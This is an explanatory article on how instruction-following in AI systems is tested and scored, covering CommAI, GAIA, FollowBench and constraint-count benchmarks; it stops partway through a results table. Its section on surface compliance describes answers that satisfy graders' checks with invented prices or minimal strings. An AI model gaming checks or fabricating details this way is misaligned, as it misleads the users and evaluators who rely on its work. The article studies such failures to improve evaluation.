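# Testing General AI with Progressively Harder Open-Ended Instructions

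## What an instruction-following test consists of

An instruction-following test measures how reliably an AI system does what a person asks for in ordinary language. The tester gives the system an instruction, and a grader, which may be a person, a short program or another AI system, decides which of the instruction's conditions the answer meets. The tester turns those decisions into a score, and can repeat the process with harder and harder instructions to find where the system starts to fail. The systems tested are now mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the idea is older than those products. CommAI, a 2017 proposal, described evaluating general AI through tasks given in language.

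Suppose a host types, "Six guests are coming to dinner on Friday, one of them vegetarian. Plan a meal for under $60, answer in a table, and stay under 150 words." This instruction has five requirements, each a condition that an answer can meet or fail. The meal must feed six, include a proper dinner for the vegetarian, and cost less than $60. The answer must be in a table and stay under 150 words. Many papers call a requirement a "constraint" or "criterion."

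Language models did not at first follow requests like this, because a model such as GPT-3 had only learned to predict the next word of internet text, as OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei and Bosma further trained a model on more than 60 existing datasets rephrased as instructions, and it improved on kinds of task not included in that training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had people write good answers and rank GPT-3's outputs, then used the rankings as a reward signal. The rankers preferred a small model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

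### Open-ended and closed instructions

"How many tablespoons are there in a cup?" is a closed instruction because it has one right answer, which a grader can compare with the system's answer. The host's request is open-ended. Lentil curry and mushroom risotto would both be acceptable, as would many other answers, so there is no single reference answer.

Open-ended requests make up a large part of what people send to chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 37,426 real queries to GPT-4 and used another model to classify them. It labelled 26,070 as open-ended, such as a request for a tip on staying organised at work, and 8,817 as closed-ended, such as a question about the number of atoms in a given mass of sulfur. When people checked 100 of the open-ended queries, a majority of the three raters agreed with the label for 89% of them. The collection covers only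 short, single-turn queries in English, so the ratio of about three to one may not hold for all use. A few years earlier, Ouyang and colleagues similarly found that about 57% of prompts from OpenAI's customers called for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

The line between the two kinds is blurry. For some queries in the check by Jiang and colleagues, one rater thought there were fewer than three reasonable answers, while the other two thought there were more than twenty. An instruction can also have several requirements and remain open-ended. The host's five conditions rule out most dinners but still allow a great many.

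This creates the main problem in grading such a test. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, point out that for tasks like this a tester cannot write down even a finite list of correct answers, and that what counts as success often depends on context. An answer key therefore doesn't work. Testers usually ask a smaller question about each requirement instead of asking whether the dinner plan as a whole is "right".

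### Two ways to make an instruction harder

A tester can make the simple request "Plan a dinner" harder by adding the six guests, the vegetarian, the budget and the table one at a time, and can treat each addition as a difficulty level. FollowBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), adds one requirement at each level in this way. Ouyang and colleagues had already noticed that their model did worse when a request combined several explicit conditions, such as a list of ten films from the 1930s set in France. None of those conditions is difficult alone, but the system has to satisfy all of them in one answer, and meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. In the dinner request, a fuller menu for the vegetarian uses up both the budget and the word limit.

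The tester can also state fewer requirements instead of more. A host who says only "Organise my dinner on Friday" may want exactly the same things. The six names are in the calendar, and one guest mentioned in a message last month that she had stopped eating meat. The assistant has to find these requirements before it can meet them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests models on such cases. In one, the user asks the assistant to delete old documents to free up space, and any sensible user would expect it to spare active projects and files with no backup. The best of 16 models met every hidden requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. The figure is a poor measure of everyday reliability, because the test excludes any scenario that all the leading models could pass, but it shows that models which handle explicit instructions well can miss implicit ones.

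A system that misses an unstated requirement may also give no sign of it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines research agents, which search the web and write up what they find. Given a vague query, they may return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question than the user intended, usually without signalling that anything was missing. Similarly, a system asked to plan a dinner might return a neat plan for two people without mentioning that it guessed the number of guests.

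A tester can read stated requirements straight from the instruction, and nobody can complain that the system had no way of knowing them. For unstated requirements, somebody has to decide what a reasonable person would have expected, and people may disagree. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two experts review each scenario, partly to make sure that the system could discover the hidden requirement and that the expectation wasn't a quirk of the scenario's author. The number of stated requirements is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. If the host adds "one guest is vegetarian" to the short request, the instruction gains a stated requirement but becomes easier, because the assistant no longer has to find that out.

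### Program checks and model judges

Some requirements are simple enough for a short program to check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses only such requirements. Its 541 prompts cover 25 kinds, including word limits, compulsory keywords, a ban on commas and a set number of bullet points. For the dinner plan, one program would count the words and return 1 if there were fewer than 150 and 0 otherwise. Another would look for the characters that mark the rows and columns of a table. The same answer always gets the same verdict, and each check takes very little computation. But *The Compliance Gap* (2026) notes that such programs can only check what appears in the text of the answer. A program can add up the prices in the host's table, but it can't check whether they match what the shop charges.

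A word counter can't check whether a menu gives a vegetarian guest a proper dinner. For such requirements, testers write a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language, and have a model judge the answer against it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric "atomic" only if every item is a yes-or-no question, such as whether every course includes something the vegetarian guest can eat. The judge then decides whether the answer meets each criterion, not how well. In *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), the person who wrote each prompt also wrote its criteria, up to 20 of them, which helps keep them close to what the writer wanted. A language model then judged each criterion separately. Rubrics cover requirements that a word counter can't, but the verdict depends on the judge, and two judges can disagree about the same menu.

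Programs and model judges can split the grading of a task. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used programs to grade every rubric item they could settle and a model judge for the rest. Of about 10,000 items, programs graded 2,044 and the judge graded 7,959, so the judge did most of the grading even though programs were preferred.

Rubric items need not count equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) writes the score of a single answer as a weighted sum,

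$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k ,$$

where K is the number of criteria, each verdict v is 1 or 0, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose the host gives the vegetarian's meal a weight of 0.4, the six portions and the budget 0.2 each, and the table and the word limit 0.1 each. A plan that ignores the vegetarian but gets everything else right then scores 0.6, while a plan whose only fault is that it comes as a paragraph scores 0.9. With equal weights both would score 0.8.

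### From verdicts to a score

Most instruction-following benchmarks report one or both of two simpler numbers. Let N be the number of tasks, let task *i* have kᵢ requirements, and let vᵢⱼ be the verdict on its *j*-th requirement, 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The task pass rate is the share of tasks on which the answer meets every requirement:

$$\text{task pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{j=1}^{k_i} v_{ij}$$

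The product does the work here. Multiplying ones gives one, but a single zero makes the whole product zero, so one miss fails the task. The requirement pass rate is the share of single requirements met, counted over all tasks:

$$\text{requirement pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i} v_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i}$$

Now give the system four meals to plan, each with five requirements, and let it slip twice.

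| Task | Requirements met | What went wrong | Product of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday dinner | 5 of 5 | nothing | 1 |
| Sunday brunch | 4 of 5 | over budget | 0 |
| Picnic | 4 of 5 | no table | 0 |
| Birthday lunch | 5 of 5 | nothing | 1 |

The system met 18 of 20 requirements, so its requirement pass rate is 90%. It passed two of the four tasks, so its task pass rate is 50%. If both misses had been in the brunch plan, the requirement pass rate would still be 90%, but the task pass rate would be 75%. The task pass rate depends on how the misses are spread across the tasks as well as how many there are.

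Real results show the same gap. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it met 83.6% of single requirements and fully satisfied 76.9% of prompts, most of which had few requirements. Xu and colleagues' rubric tasks have 6.8 items on average. Across 14 models, the answers met 90.6% of the items, but the best model passed only 76.5% of the tasks and the worst 53.0%. Comparing two published scores therefore requires first checking whether each one measures single requirements met or whole tasks passed.

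Papers use different names for the two rates. Zhou and colleagues call them prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, while *MDP-GRPO* (2026) calls them "hard" and "soft" success rates. *MDP-GRPO* also calculates the soft rate slightly differently, by finding the share of requirements met in each task and averaging those shares. *SciMIF* (2026) reports both versions under separate names. The two versions are equal whenever all tasks have the same number of requirements, but can otherwise differ a good deal. If a system meets both requirements of one task and four of the eight in another, it has met 6 of 10 overall, or 60%, but the average of 100% and 50% is 75%.

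For the host, the task pass rate is probably the more useful number, since a plan that fails on one point may need redoing. But it is crude, because a missing table and a missing vegetarian meal both fail the task. The requirement pass rate gives credit for partial success, and a breakdown by requirement type shows developers where a model goes wrong.

### Surface compliance

Both rates rely on the grader's verdicts being right. Suppose the assistant returns a 120-word table that lists six portions of roast chicken, a "vegetarian option" and a total of $58. The vegetarian option is a bread roll, and the assistant made up the prices. The word counter and the table check return 1, the prices add up to less than $60, and a hurried judge finds six portions and a vegetarian option. The answer passes all five checks, even though the dinner would leave one guest hungry and may well cost $90. This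 is called surface compliance, which means that an answer meets the checkable wording of a request without doing what the request was for.

Zhou and Shbita used IFEval to test a "system" that outputs the string AAA whatever the prompt. It scored 17.55 out of 100, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. A fixed string happens to satisfy some rules about length and letters, so a system can earn part of the score without using the prompt. This doesn't mean that a model scoring 95 got there by a similar trick, because the string failed every requirement that depended on content.

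According to Xu and colleagues, the leading models now score nearly perfectly on IFEval. The benchmark therefore no longer separates the best models, a problem researchers call saturation. Testers have responded with harder levels, some with more stated requirements and some with more left unstated. But graders at the harder levels still assess only what their checks cover. A high score at a hard level may mean that the system kept track of many conditions and worked out what the host needed. It may also mean that the system learned, from training on similar tasks, to produce the features that graders look for.

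## Why instruction following has been proposed as a test of general AI

A general-purpose machine is only useful to people who can tell it what they want, and for most people the easiest way to do that is in words. For this reason, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research (2017) proposed, in *CommAI*, a test of general AI in which a system follows instructions. They thought that most research went into single applications such as machine translation because nobody had an objective way to measure progress toward anything broader. They listed what an AI would need to be useful, rather than trying to define intelligence, and then built tasks to match the list.

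### What a useful general AI needs

Language comes first on the list. People must be able to give the system tasks, understand what it reports back and teach it new skills. The language in the test can be very limited, because a system that learns fast can pick up the rest later. The tasks don't have to be about language either. Moving a red block over a blue one would qualify, as long as the instruction and feedback came in words.

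The system must also get better at learning from task to task. Baroni and colleagues imagined an AI that works on a scientific problem in the morning and stocks the fridge at night. A test for such an AI should supply a steady stream of new tasks and record how much data the system needs for each, with no separate training period beforehand. The tasks should be related, to favor systems that store solutions to small problems and recombine them, which researchers call compositional learning.

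Children learn complicated things with less and less explicit reward as they grow up. A useful AI should likewise come to need less reward, and to learn from a remark such as "wrong" or from watching another system do the task correctly.

The connection between the system and the world should be as general as possible, so that nobody has to reprogram the system for each new use. In CommAI, the system receives one bit and sends one bit at each time step. It has to learn that groups of bits make letters and that letters make instructions.

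Baroni and colleagues saw the four properties as prerequisites for teaching a system anything more advanced, and did not think a system with all four would be fully intelligent.

### The CommAI-mini tasks

CommAI-mini is a small set of tasks that meets many of these demands. In each task, a program called the environment sends the learner (the AI system under test) a description of a pattern, and then either a string of letters to check against it or an order to produce one that fits. If the learner gets it wrong, the environment sends the right answer. The tasks come in five sets, which Baroni and colleagues compared to the levels of a video game.

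| Set | Description | A string that fits | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | ABAB | remembering one pattern |
| 2 | AB or CD | ABAB | remembering several patterns |
| 3 | AB and CF | ABCFABAB | checking that every pattern appears |
| 4 | not AB and anything | ADFCFHGHADDDB | checking that a pattern is absent |
| 5 | AB and CF | the learner writes its own | producing a string |

In set 1, the string must consist of one pattern, written one or more times. CCCC fits the description "C", and FJG fits "FJG". Longer patterns take more memory, so difficulty within the set rises slightly with pattern length. The letters change every time ("AB" and "LK" are two instances of the same task), so a learner can't succeed by memorising strings.

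Set 2 adds "or", so a learner that can look for one pattern now has to hold two or three in memory, as in "FAB or GH or MIL". The set also introduces the word "anything", which any string satisfies.

Set 3 uses "and", so looking up permitted patterns is no longer enough. ABAB fits "AB or CF" but not "AB and CF", because CF never appears. The learner needs everything it used for set 2, plus a way to track which patterns it has found. FollowBench and similar modern tests make the same change when they add another requirement to an instruction.

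Set 4 adds "not". ADFCFHGHADDDB fits "not AB and anything" because neither of its As stands directly before its B. A learner must read the whole string to confirm that AB is absent, but it can confirm that AB is present as soon as it finds one. The set also combines the two operators, as in "not AB and CF and anything". By convention, "not" applies only to AB here, so the learner doesn't have to deal with brackets.

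All of these tasks have a closed answer, true or false. Set 5 uses the same descriptions, but the learner must produce a string that fits the one it is given. Many strings fit "AB and CF", so these instructions are open-ended, although a program can still check every answer. Baroni and colleagues expected a compositional learner to learn production much faster if it had already learned recognition, and vice versa.

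### The shortest permitted string

Baroni and colleagues noticed a weakness in set 5. A learner can solve every production task by giving the shortest string that the description permits. If the description has no "and", this mostly means copying its first capital letters. For example, a learner told to produce a string for "AB or CD" can answer AB.

AB is a correct answer, so the environment has to accept it. But the tester wanted to know whether the learner understood what the description allows, and a learner can copy two letters without knowing that patterns can repeat or that "or" offers a choice. This is an early case of surface compliance, and the test is too simple for a vague instruction or a careless judge to explain it.

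Their remedy was to ask for two different strings, so that the learner has to remember its first answer and plan the second around it. This helps, but a slightly longer trick may get round it too. For "C", a learner could always send C and then CC. They also suggested harder follow-ups, such as switching the capitals and small letters, or showing the learner some strings and asking it to write the description. They would have been impressed even if it answered that last task with "anything", which is always true but tells the tester almost nothing.

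### What became of the conjecture

Baroni and colleagues conjectured that the machine learning methods of 2017 could not solve these tasks "without astronomical amounts of training examples", even though the tasks look trivial to anyone who can read.

A contest that year roughly tested the conjecture. GoodAI, a company in Prague, offered prizes for agents that could learn a series of tasks modelled on CommAI-mini, using what they learned from earlier tasks to learn later ones faster. Rosa (2017) reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but only 13 submissions arrived. Eight of them included a working agent, according to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*. No agent finished the evaluation, and the best completed just under 25% of the tasks. Some used all 24 hours of their computing time on the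 first task.

This fits the conjecture but doesn't test it cleanly. GoodAI had changed and extended the tasks, and added a scrambler that made them considerably harder. It also used bytes instead of bits and, according to the General AI Challenge's code repository, allowed negative rewards. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017) wrote in *General AI Challenge Round One* that an agent did not need to process natural language to solve the tasks, which removes much of the reason for calling them instructions. Eight agents, at least one of them built on evenings and weekends, are also a small sample of what the field could do.

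SCAN, a simplified version of CommAI's navigation tasks, gave clearer evidence about recombining skills. *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), by Lake and Baroni, introduced it. SCAN has 20,910 commands built from words such as "jump" and "turn left", and the learner must translate each into a sequence of actions. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) sums up the results. The neural networks of the time were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample of the whole set, but they did very badly when the test required longer action sequences than those in training, or combining words they had learned separately.

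Today's language models can do at least the simplest kind of CommAI-mini task. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, gave models one written pattern, "ab" followed by one or more copies of "abc", and asked whether each of 100 strings matched it. Each string either matched or was one letter off. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and GPT-5 all scored 100%. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because these models had learned from enormous amounts of text, an approach the conjecture had set aside. That text no doubt included many explanations of such patterns.

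Gupta and colleagues also ran a version with no written pattern. They picked rules at random from a simple family and showed the model a sequence of letters, each followed by a 1 or 0 according to the rule. The model had to predict the last digit. With plain prompts, GPT-5 was right 83.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 86.9%. A crude program that found earlier occurrences of the same five symbols and copied whatever came next reached 93.5%. But when the prompt explained what kind of rule it was, GPT-5 reached 96.7%, about the same as a search through every possible rule. So the models of 2025 were much better at using a description than at learning without one. That supports the view that language is a powerful way to teach a machine, but it also means that success on described tasks is weak evidence of how well a model learns undescribed ones.

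Language models still have trouble with harder versions of the CommAI-mini tasks. CommAI-mini uses only part of the simplest class in the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks patterns by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) tested models on recognising and producing strings at every level of the hierarchy. Harder tasks substantially affected the models' accuracy and the length of their reasoning, and ordinary programs did the same tasks far more efficiently.

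### Questions that are easy for people

Some researchers objected to CommAI's artificiality from the start. *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence* (2017) called the environment too broad, because its tasks need not relate to those people face, and too narrow, because it removed the natural structure of sights and sounds that a learner might use. The paper still described CommAI as a potentially useful tool.

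GAIA, a benchmark from Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT, by contrast uses the open web. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) argued in *GAIA* against seeking tasks that are ever harder for humans, since machines were already doing well on law and chemistry exams. They wanted questions that are simple for a person, if sometimes tedious, but that a machine can answer only by getting a long chain of steps right.

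One of the easier questions is how many patients a particular acne trial enrolled, as listed on a US government website. The answer is 90. One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The system has to identify the one who looks smaller, find the group of astronauts he trained with, work out which member spent the least time in space, and give that person's surname and minutes in space. People took about 6 minutes to answer the simplest questions and 17 to answer the most complex.

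GAIA has three levels of difficulty, which add steps and tools instead of requirements. Level 1 takes at most about five steps and one tool. Level 2 takes roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and level 3 has no limit on either. The boundaries are loose because Mialon and colleagues counted the steps a human annotator took, and a machine may take a different route to the answer.

All 466 GAIA questions have a single short answer, which a program compares with the answer key. Mialon and colleagues chose this format because they distrusted the ways of grading open-ended work. People can't easily judge a whole book written by an AI, and in their view a model judge can't evaluate models that are better than it is. Questions of this kind have to be written carefully. Two further annotators answered each one independently, and only 68% passed without changes. Many also contain more detail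 than a real user would include, as Mialon and colleagues acknowledged. A good assistant would be able to handle vaguer requests, but GAIA doesn't measure that, and it doesn't grade how the system reached its answer.

When the benchmark launched in November 2023, human annotators answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The researchers helped GPT-4's score by picking plugins by hand for each question, but it still scored below about 30% on level 1 and answered no level 3 questions correctly.

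The gap has since closed. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* lists an entry from 3 June 2026 that scored 93.36% overall and 97.85%, 91.82% and 87.76% on the three levels. The entry combines four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Hugging Face has closed the board for the public practice questions because it was "no longer informative". According to Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, GAIA's successor adds unclear instructions, an environment that changes during the task, and time limits. More broadly, tests that designers expect to last for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

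Mialon and colleagues wrote that a system able to solve GAIA would arguably be a competent general AI. A score above the annotators' shows that machines can now do this kind of research. Whether it also shows generality depends on how the system acquired the skill, which a table of final answers can't show.

### Skill and the ability to learn

Chollet's central criticism of AI testing in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is that a system's score on a given task measures its engineer's effort as well as its own ability. An engineer can raise a system's skill at the task as far as she likes by building in knowledge of it or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. To compare two systems, a tester has to consider how much each one knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks were from anything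 it had already seen.

Chollet concluded that no task proves intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. Chess shows why people find this hard to accept. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can reasonably infer that they could learn other things. A chess program may play well without being able to learn anything, because its skill reflects the intelligence of its programmers.

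CommAI largely avoids this criticism because it was meant to record how much data a learner needs for each new task. GAIA and most later instruction-following benchmarks don't record this. They give a finished model a set of prompts and report the share it got right. Chollet accepted that a score on a task is a good measure if doing that task is all you want from the system. For example, a company choosing an assistant to write product descriptions in a fixed format doesn't need to know how it learned to do so.

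Chollet's tests now include ARC-AGI-3, which drops instructions and leaves the player to work out what to do. Harvey reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (2026) that leading models scored under 1% and people scored 100% when the test launched in March 2026.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) had become "a term of hype", with companies setting standards low enough to meet. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" of whether a machine can do a job. A judge designs several days of work for either a machine or a skilled professional, using a computer with a browser and video calls. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls while receiving feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the human.

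Ng's main point is that the judge doesn't reveal the work in advance. AI teams end up tuning their models to a fixed test set, at least indirectly, and such a set covers only a narrow range of abilities. His test also brings back two CommAI goals that most benchmarks left out, since the candidate has to learn on the job and respond to spoken or written feedback. The obvious drawbacks are cost and consistency. Researchers can run hundreds of benchmark prompts overnight, whereas a week of call-centre work set by one judge gives a single, expensive result that another judge might not reproduce.

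Some people also doubt the idea itself. A reader in a forum thread on *The Batch*, Ng's newsletter, questioned whether a human judge could design a job that is truly new to a model, since any workable job uses familiar tools and ideas that the model's training data already covers. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that argues against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person, which is the standard Ng's pass mark uses.

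### Can a test measure partial progress?

All these tests assume that a system can be partway to general AI and that its score will show this. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, doubted this. They pointed out that researchers can never agree on a halfway test. In the "coffee test", for example, a robot must enter an unfamiliar American house and make coffee. Some researchers think only an advanced general AI could pass, while others expect that someone will eventually build a robot specialized for making coffee.

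Goertzel and Wigmore offered an explanation. If general intelligence needs, say, ten components working together, a system with eight may be badly impaired, and one with six may hardly work at all. There may also be, for any single task, a much simpler special-purpose program that beats the six-component system. If so, such a program will score higher than the unfinished general AI on every halfway test, even though it isn't progress toward one. They called this "tricky cognitive synergy" and admitted that they had not proved it. If it is true, developers shouldn't worry much about unimpressive intermediate results.

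A test made of levels seems vulnerable to this argument, because each level is a halfway test. CommAI-mini is certainly vulnerable to it. A competent programmer could write a short program that reads "AB and CF", checks for both patterns and passes all five sets, and nobody would call that program a step toward general AI. Reaching level 3 of 5 can't mean that a system is 60% of the way there.

Russell Wallace replied, in a mailing-list discussion that Goertzel added below the post, that a test of general ability should combine many different tasks, since a robot built to make coffee would fail the others. Goertzel answered that somebody must decide how much each task counts, and that different weights will rank different systems first. A test that requires a system to pass every task needs no weights, but somebody still has to choose the tasks.

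Richard Loosemore said he would take a coffee-making robot seriously only if it could show a history of learning the skills that led up to making coffee. Goertzel objected that someone could cheat by programming in the finished skill and having the system reveal it gradually.

The rules that Feyereisl and colleagues wrote for the 2017 contest go a long way toward meeting this objection. Let ϱ be the number of steps an agent needs to solve a task. The agent α passes the learning check if

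$$\varrho(\alpha_{(T_1,T_2)},\,T_3) \;<\; \varrho(\alpha,\,T_3),$$

where the agent on the left has already learned tasks 1 and 2 and the one on the right is a fresh copy. If a fresh copy needs 10,000 steps for task 3, and the experienced one needs 2,000, the earlier tasks have evidently helped. A second check makes sure that learning task 3 hasn't made the agent much slower at task 2. The organisers also kept the evaluation tasks secret, so that nobody could build in the answers.

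A program written specially for the task is just as fast without the first two tasks. It could fake an improvement by stalling at first, but the contest ranked agents by how few steps they took in total, so stalling would lower its rank. Feyereisl and colleagues conceded that passing the check doesn't guarantee that an agent really learns in the way they intended, but it is still much better evidence than a score on level 3 alone. The levels make this check possible because they are an ordered series of related tasks, so an agent can carry over what it learns from one to the next.

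The reply addresses special-purpose programs that score too high, but it helps less with an unfinished general AI that scores too low. If Goertzel and Wigmore are right about the ten components, a promising design with six of them would have failed GoodAI's contest along with all the other entries, and the organisers couldn't have distinguished it from a design with no prospects.

Goertzel and Wigmore's picture looks less likely now than it did in 2011. Mialon and colleagues noted that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, where people without specialist training get about 34.5%. The same model got only 15% on GAIA. GPT-4 was a very incomplete general assistant, but it was a single system that was already useful for many things. That is unexpected if a system with six of its ten components hardly works. Goertzel and Wigmore could answer that language models are an unusually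 broad kind of special-purpose program rather than a partly built general AI. Test scores can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the systems will become.

Modern instruction-following tests still use language and add conditions step by step, as CommAI did, but they rarely compare an experienced system with a fresh copy. They therefore mostly can't support the best answer to Goertzel and Wigmore. The tests' scores are easier to defend as measures of how well an assistant does what people ask than of how close it is to general intelligence.

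## Raising difficulty by adding requirements

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests how many requirements a system can handle before it fails. Its 820 instructions are arranged in series that add one requirement per level. One series begins with a request for five film recommendations. At level 1 the films must be Chinese, at level 2 they must also date from before 1990, and so on to level 5. The system answers each version separately.

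### The levels of FollowBench

FollowBench has five categories of requirement, plus a mixed set that combines them.

| Category | Initial request | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | recommend five films | Chinese films only | released before 1990 |
| Situation | how to be productive at home | the user now works remotely | the user has a small child |
| Style | how US states got their names | in Shakespeare's style | with some humor |
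| Format | why the moon is visible by day | in a two-column table | at most 20 words per explanation |
| Example | a question after worked examples | all examples follow one template | one example follows another template |

Not every new level adds a condition that an answer can meet or fail. Good advice should take the small child into account, but there are many ways to do so. In the example category, each level adds a distraction, but the system still has only one question to answer.

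GPT-4 and similar models drafted many of the harder versions, and people selected and corrected them. Two annotators then checked every instruction, and a third settled disagreements.

Programs grade the closed instructions, and GPT-4 judges the open-ended ones. The judge sees every version of the instruction, from the initial request to the final one, followed by the system's answer. It must list the added requirements and decide whether the answer meets each one. On a sample of 100 answers, this judge agreed with the majority of three human experts 88% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 85% of the time. Without the earlier versions, the judge's agreement fell to 79%. Seeing how the instruction grew apparently helps the judge identify the separate requirements.

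Jiang and colleagues also measured how many levels in a row a system passes, starting from level 1. Let S be 1 if the answer to series *i* at level *n* meets every requirement, and 0 otherwise. With *g* series, the measure comes to

$$\text{consecutive levels} = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\;\sum_{l=1}^{5}\;\prod_{n=1}^{l} S_{i,n}$$

If a system passes levels 1, 2 and 3, fails level 4 and passes level 5, the five products are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the series counts as 3 and the pass at level 5 adds nothing.

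In 2023, GPT-4 passed an average of 3.3 consecutive levels, GPT-3.5 2.9, and the best open model, Qwen-Chat-72B, 2.4. Between level 1 and level 5, the task pass rate fell from 84.7% to 61.9% for GPT-4 and from 60.9% to 21.4% for the small model ChatGLM3-6B. These models are long out of date, but the way they failed still matters for how such tests work.

The consecutive measure rests on the assumption that a system that can't pass one level can't pass the next. But after GPT-4 failed a level, it failed the later ones only 42.2% of the time. It even did slightly better at level 4 (73.9%) than at level 3 (70.8%). Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, attribute such reversals to small samples and the model judge, noting that the mixed set has only 17 instructions per level. Reversals can also occur because a system makes a chance error at level 2 but not at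 level 3. An average of 3.3 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 could handle three requirements and no more.

### The arithmetic of joint success

Suppose a system meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then meets two requirements together about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and twenty about 36% of the time. To meet all ten 90% of the time, it must meet each one about 99% of the time.

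A falling task pass rate therefore does not prove that a system is overloaded. A system that met the twentieth requirement as reliably as the first would still fail most twenty-requirement tasks.

Harada and colleagues tested how well multiplying a model's pass rates on individual requirements predicts its pass rate on the whole task. They gave each of 216 writing tasks between one and ten compatible requirements, all checked by programs. When they used pass rates measured with each requirement on its own, their predictions for tasks with ten requirements were off by 34 percentage points on average. The error fell to 2 points when they used rates measured with each requirement alongside nine others.

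*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o met 94% of requirements given one at a time and 85% of those given ten at a time. If it met each requirement independently, it would meet all ten 54% of the time at the first rate and about 20% of the time at the second. It actually met all ten 21% of the time. Multiplying the rates for individual requirements therefore predicts the result well for a single model, provided that the tester measures those rates with the same number of requirements in the prompt. Multiplication alone doesn't explain why adding requirements lowers the rates.

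Adding requirements makes a task harder partly because the requirements can interfere with each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gives the example of limits on the number of words, sentences and words per sentence. Any two are easier to meet than all three. In the coding tasks of Harada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines under a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. One of those five required a licence notice, which may have contained long lines.

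*SWE-IF* (2025) found a similar decline on larger coding tasks. Most leading models met every requirement in fewer than half of the tasks that had three or more.

### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) took the idea further with a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each task gives a model between 1 and 12 requirements, drawn from 36 types, and programs check all of them. Vasileva tested 15 models on 4,527 tasks, which produced 369,753 separate verdicts.

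Some requirement types also appear in IFEval, such as an exact word count or a bulleted list. Others are closer to word games, such as making every word different or starting each sentence with the last word of the previous one. One type requires a sentence that correctly states how many words the answer contains. A task with four requirements might ask for an essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has three paragraphs, has no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

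Requirements picked at random often contradict each other. An answer can't have exactly 50 words if it must have six sentences of at least ten words each, and the first letters of its sentences can't spell BRAVE if "v" is forbidden. A compatibility checker therefore compares the requirements before a task enters the test. It always blocks some pairs, and blocks others only for certain numbers, letters or words. It rejects about 32% of combinations of four requirements and about 98% of combinations of twelve.

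The checker is necessary, but the few combinations that pass it at level 12 come from a narrow part of the original pool, so the tasks there differ from those at lower levels in kind as well as in number of requirements. Such a checker also catches only the contradictions its author thought of, and passing it doesn't prove that a solution exists.

Vasileva used several controls to separate the number of requirements from their difficulty. She drew word limits and other settings from the same ranges at every level. The average difficulty of the requirements, judged by how often models met each one alone, didn't vary significantly between levels. She also sorted the tasks into easy, medium and hard thirds. At level 1 the models passed 94% of the easy third and 44% of the hard third, but at levels 9 to 12 they passed only about 1.5% of each. She randomized the order of the requirements, and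 a requirement's place in the list made almost no difference.

Pooled over the models, the requirement pass rate at level *k* closely followed

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each extra requirement left the rate at 92.2% of what it had been. Vasileva fitted this curve to levels 1 to 8, and it predicted levels 9 to 12 with an average error of 0.2 points. The task pass rate fell much faster, from 70.7% at level 1 to 5.7% at level 8 and 1.4% at level 12.

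| Model | Level at which task pass rate drops below half | Requirement pass rate, level 1 | Requirement pass rate, level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 98.4% | 80.2% |
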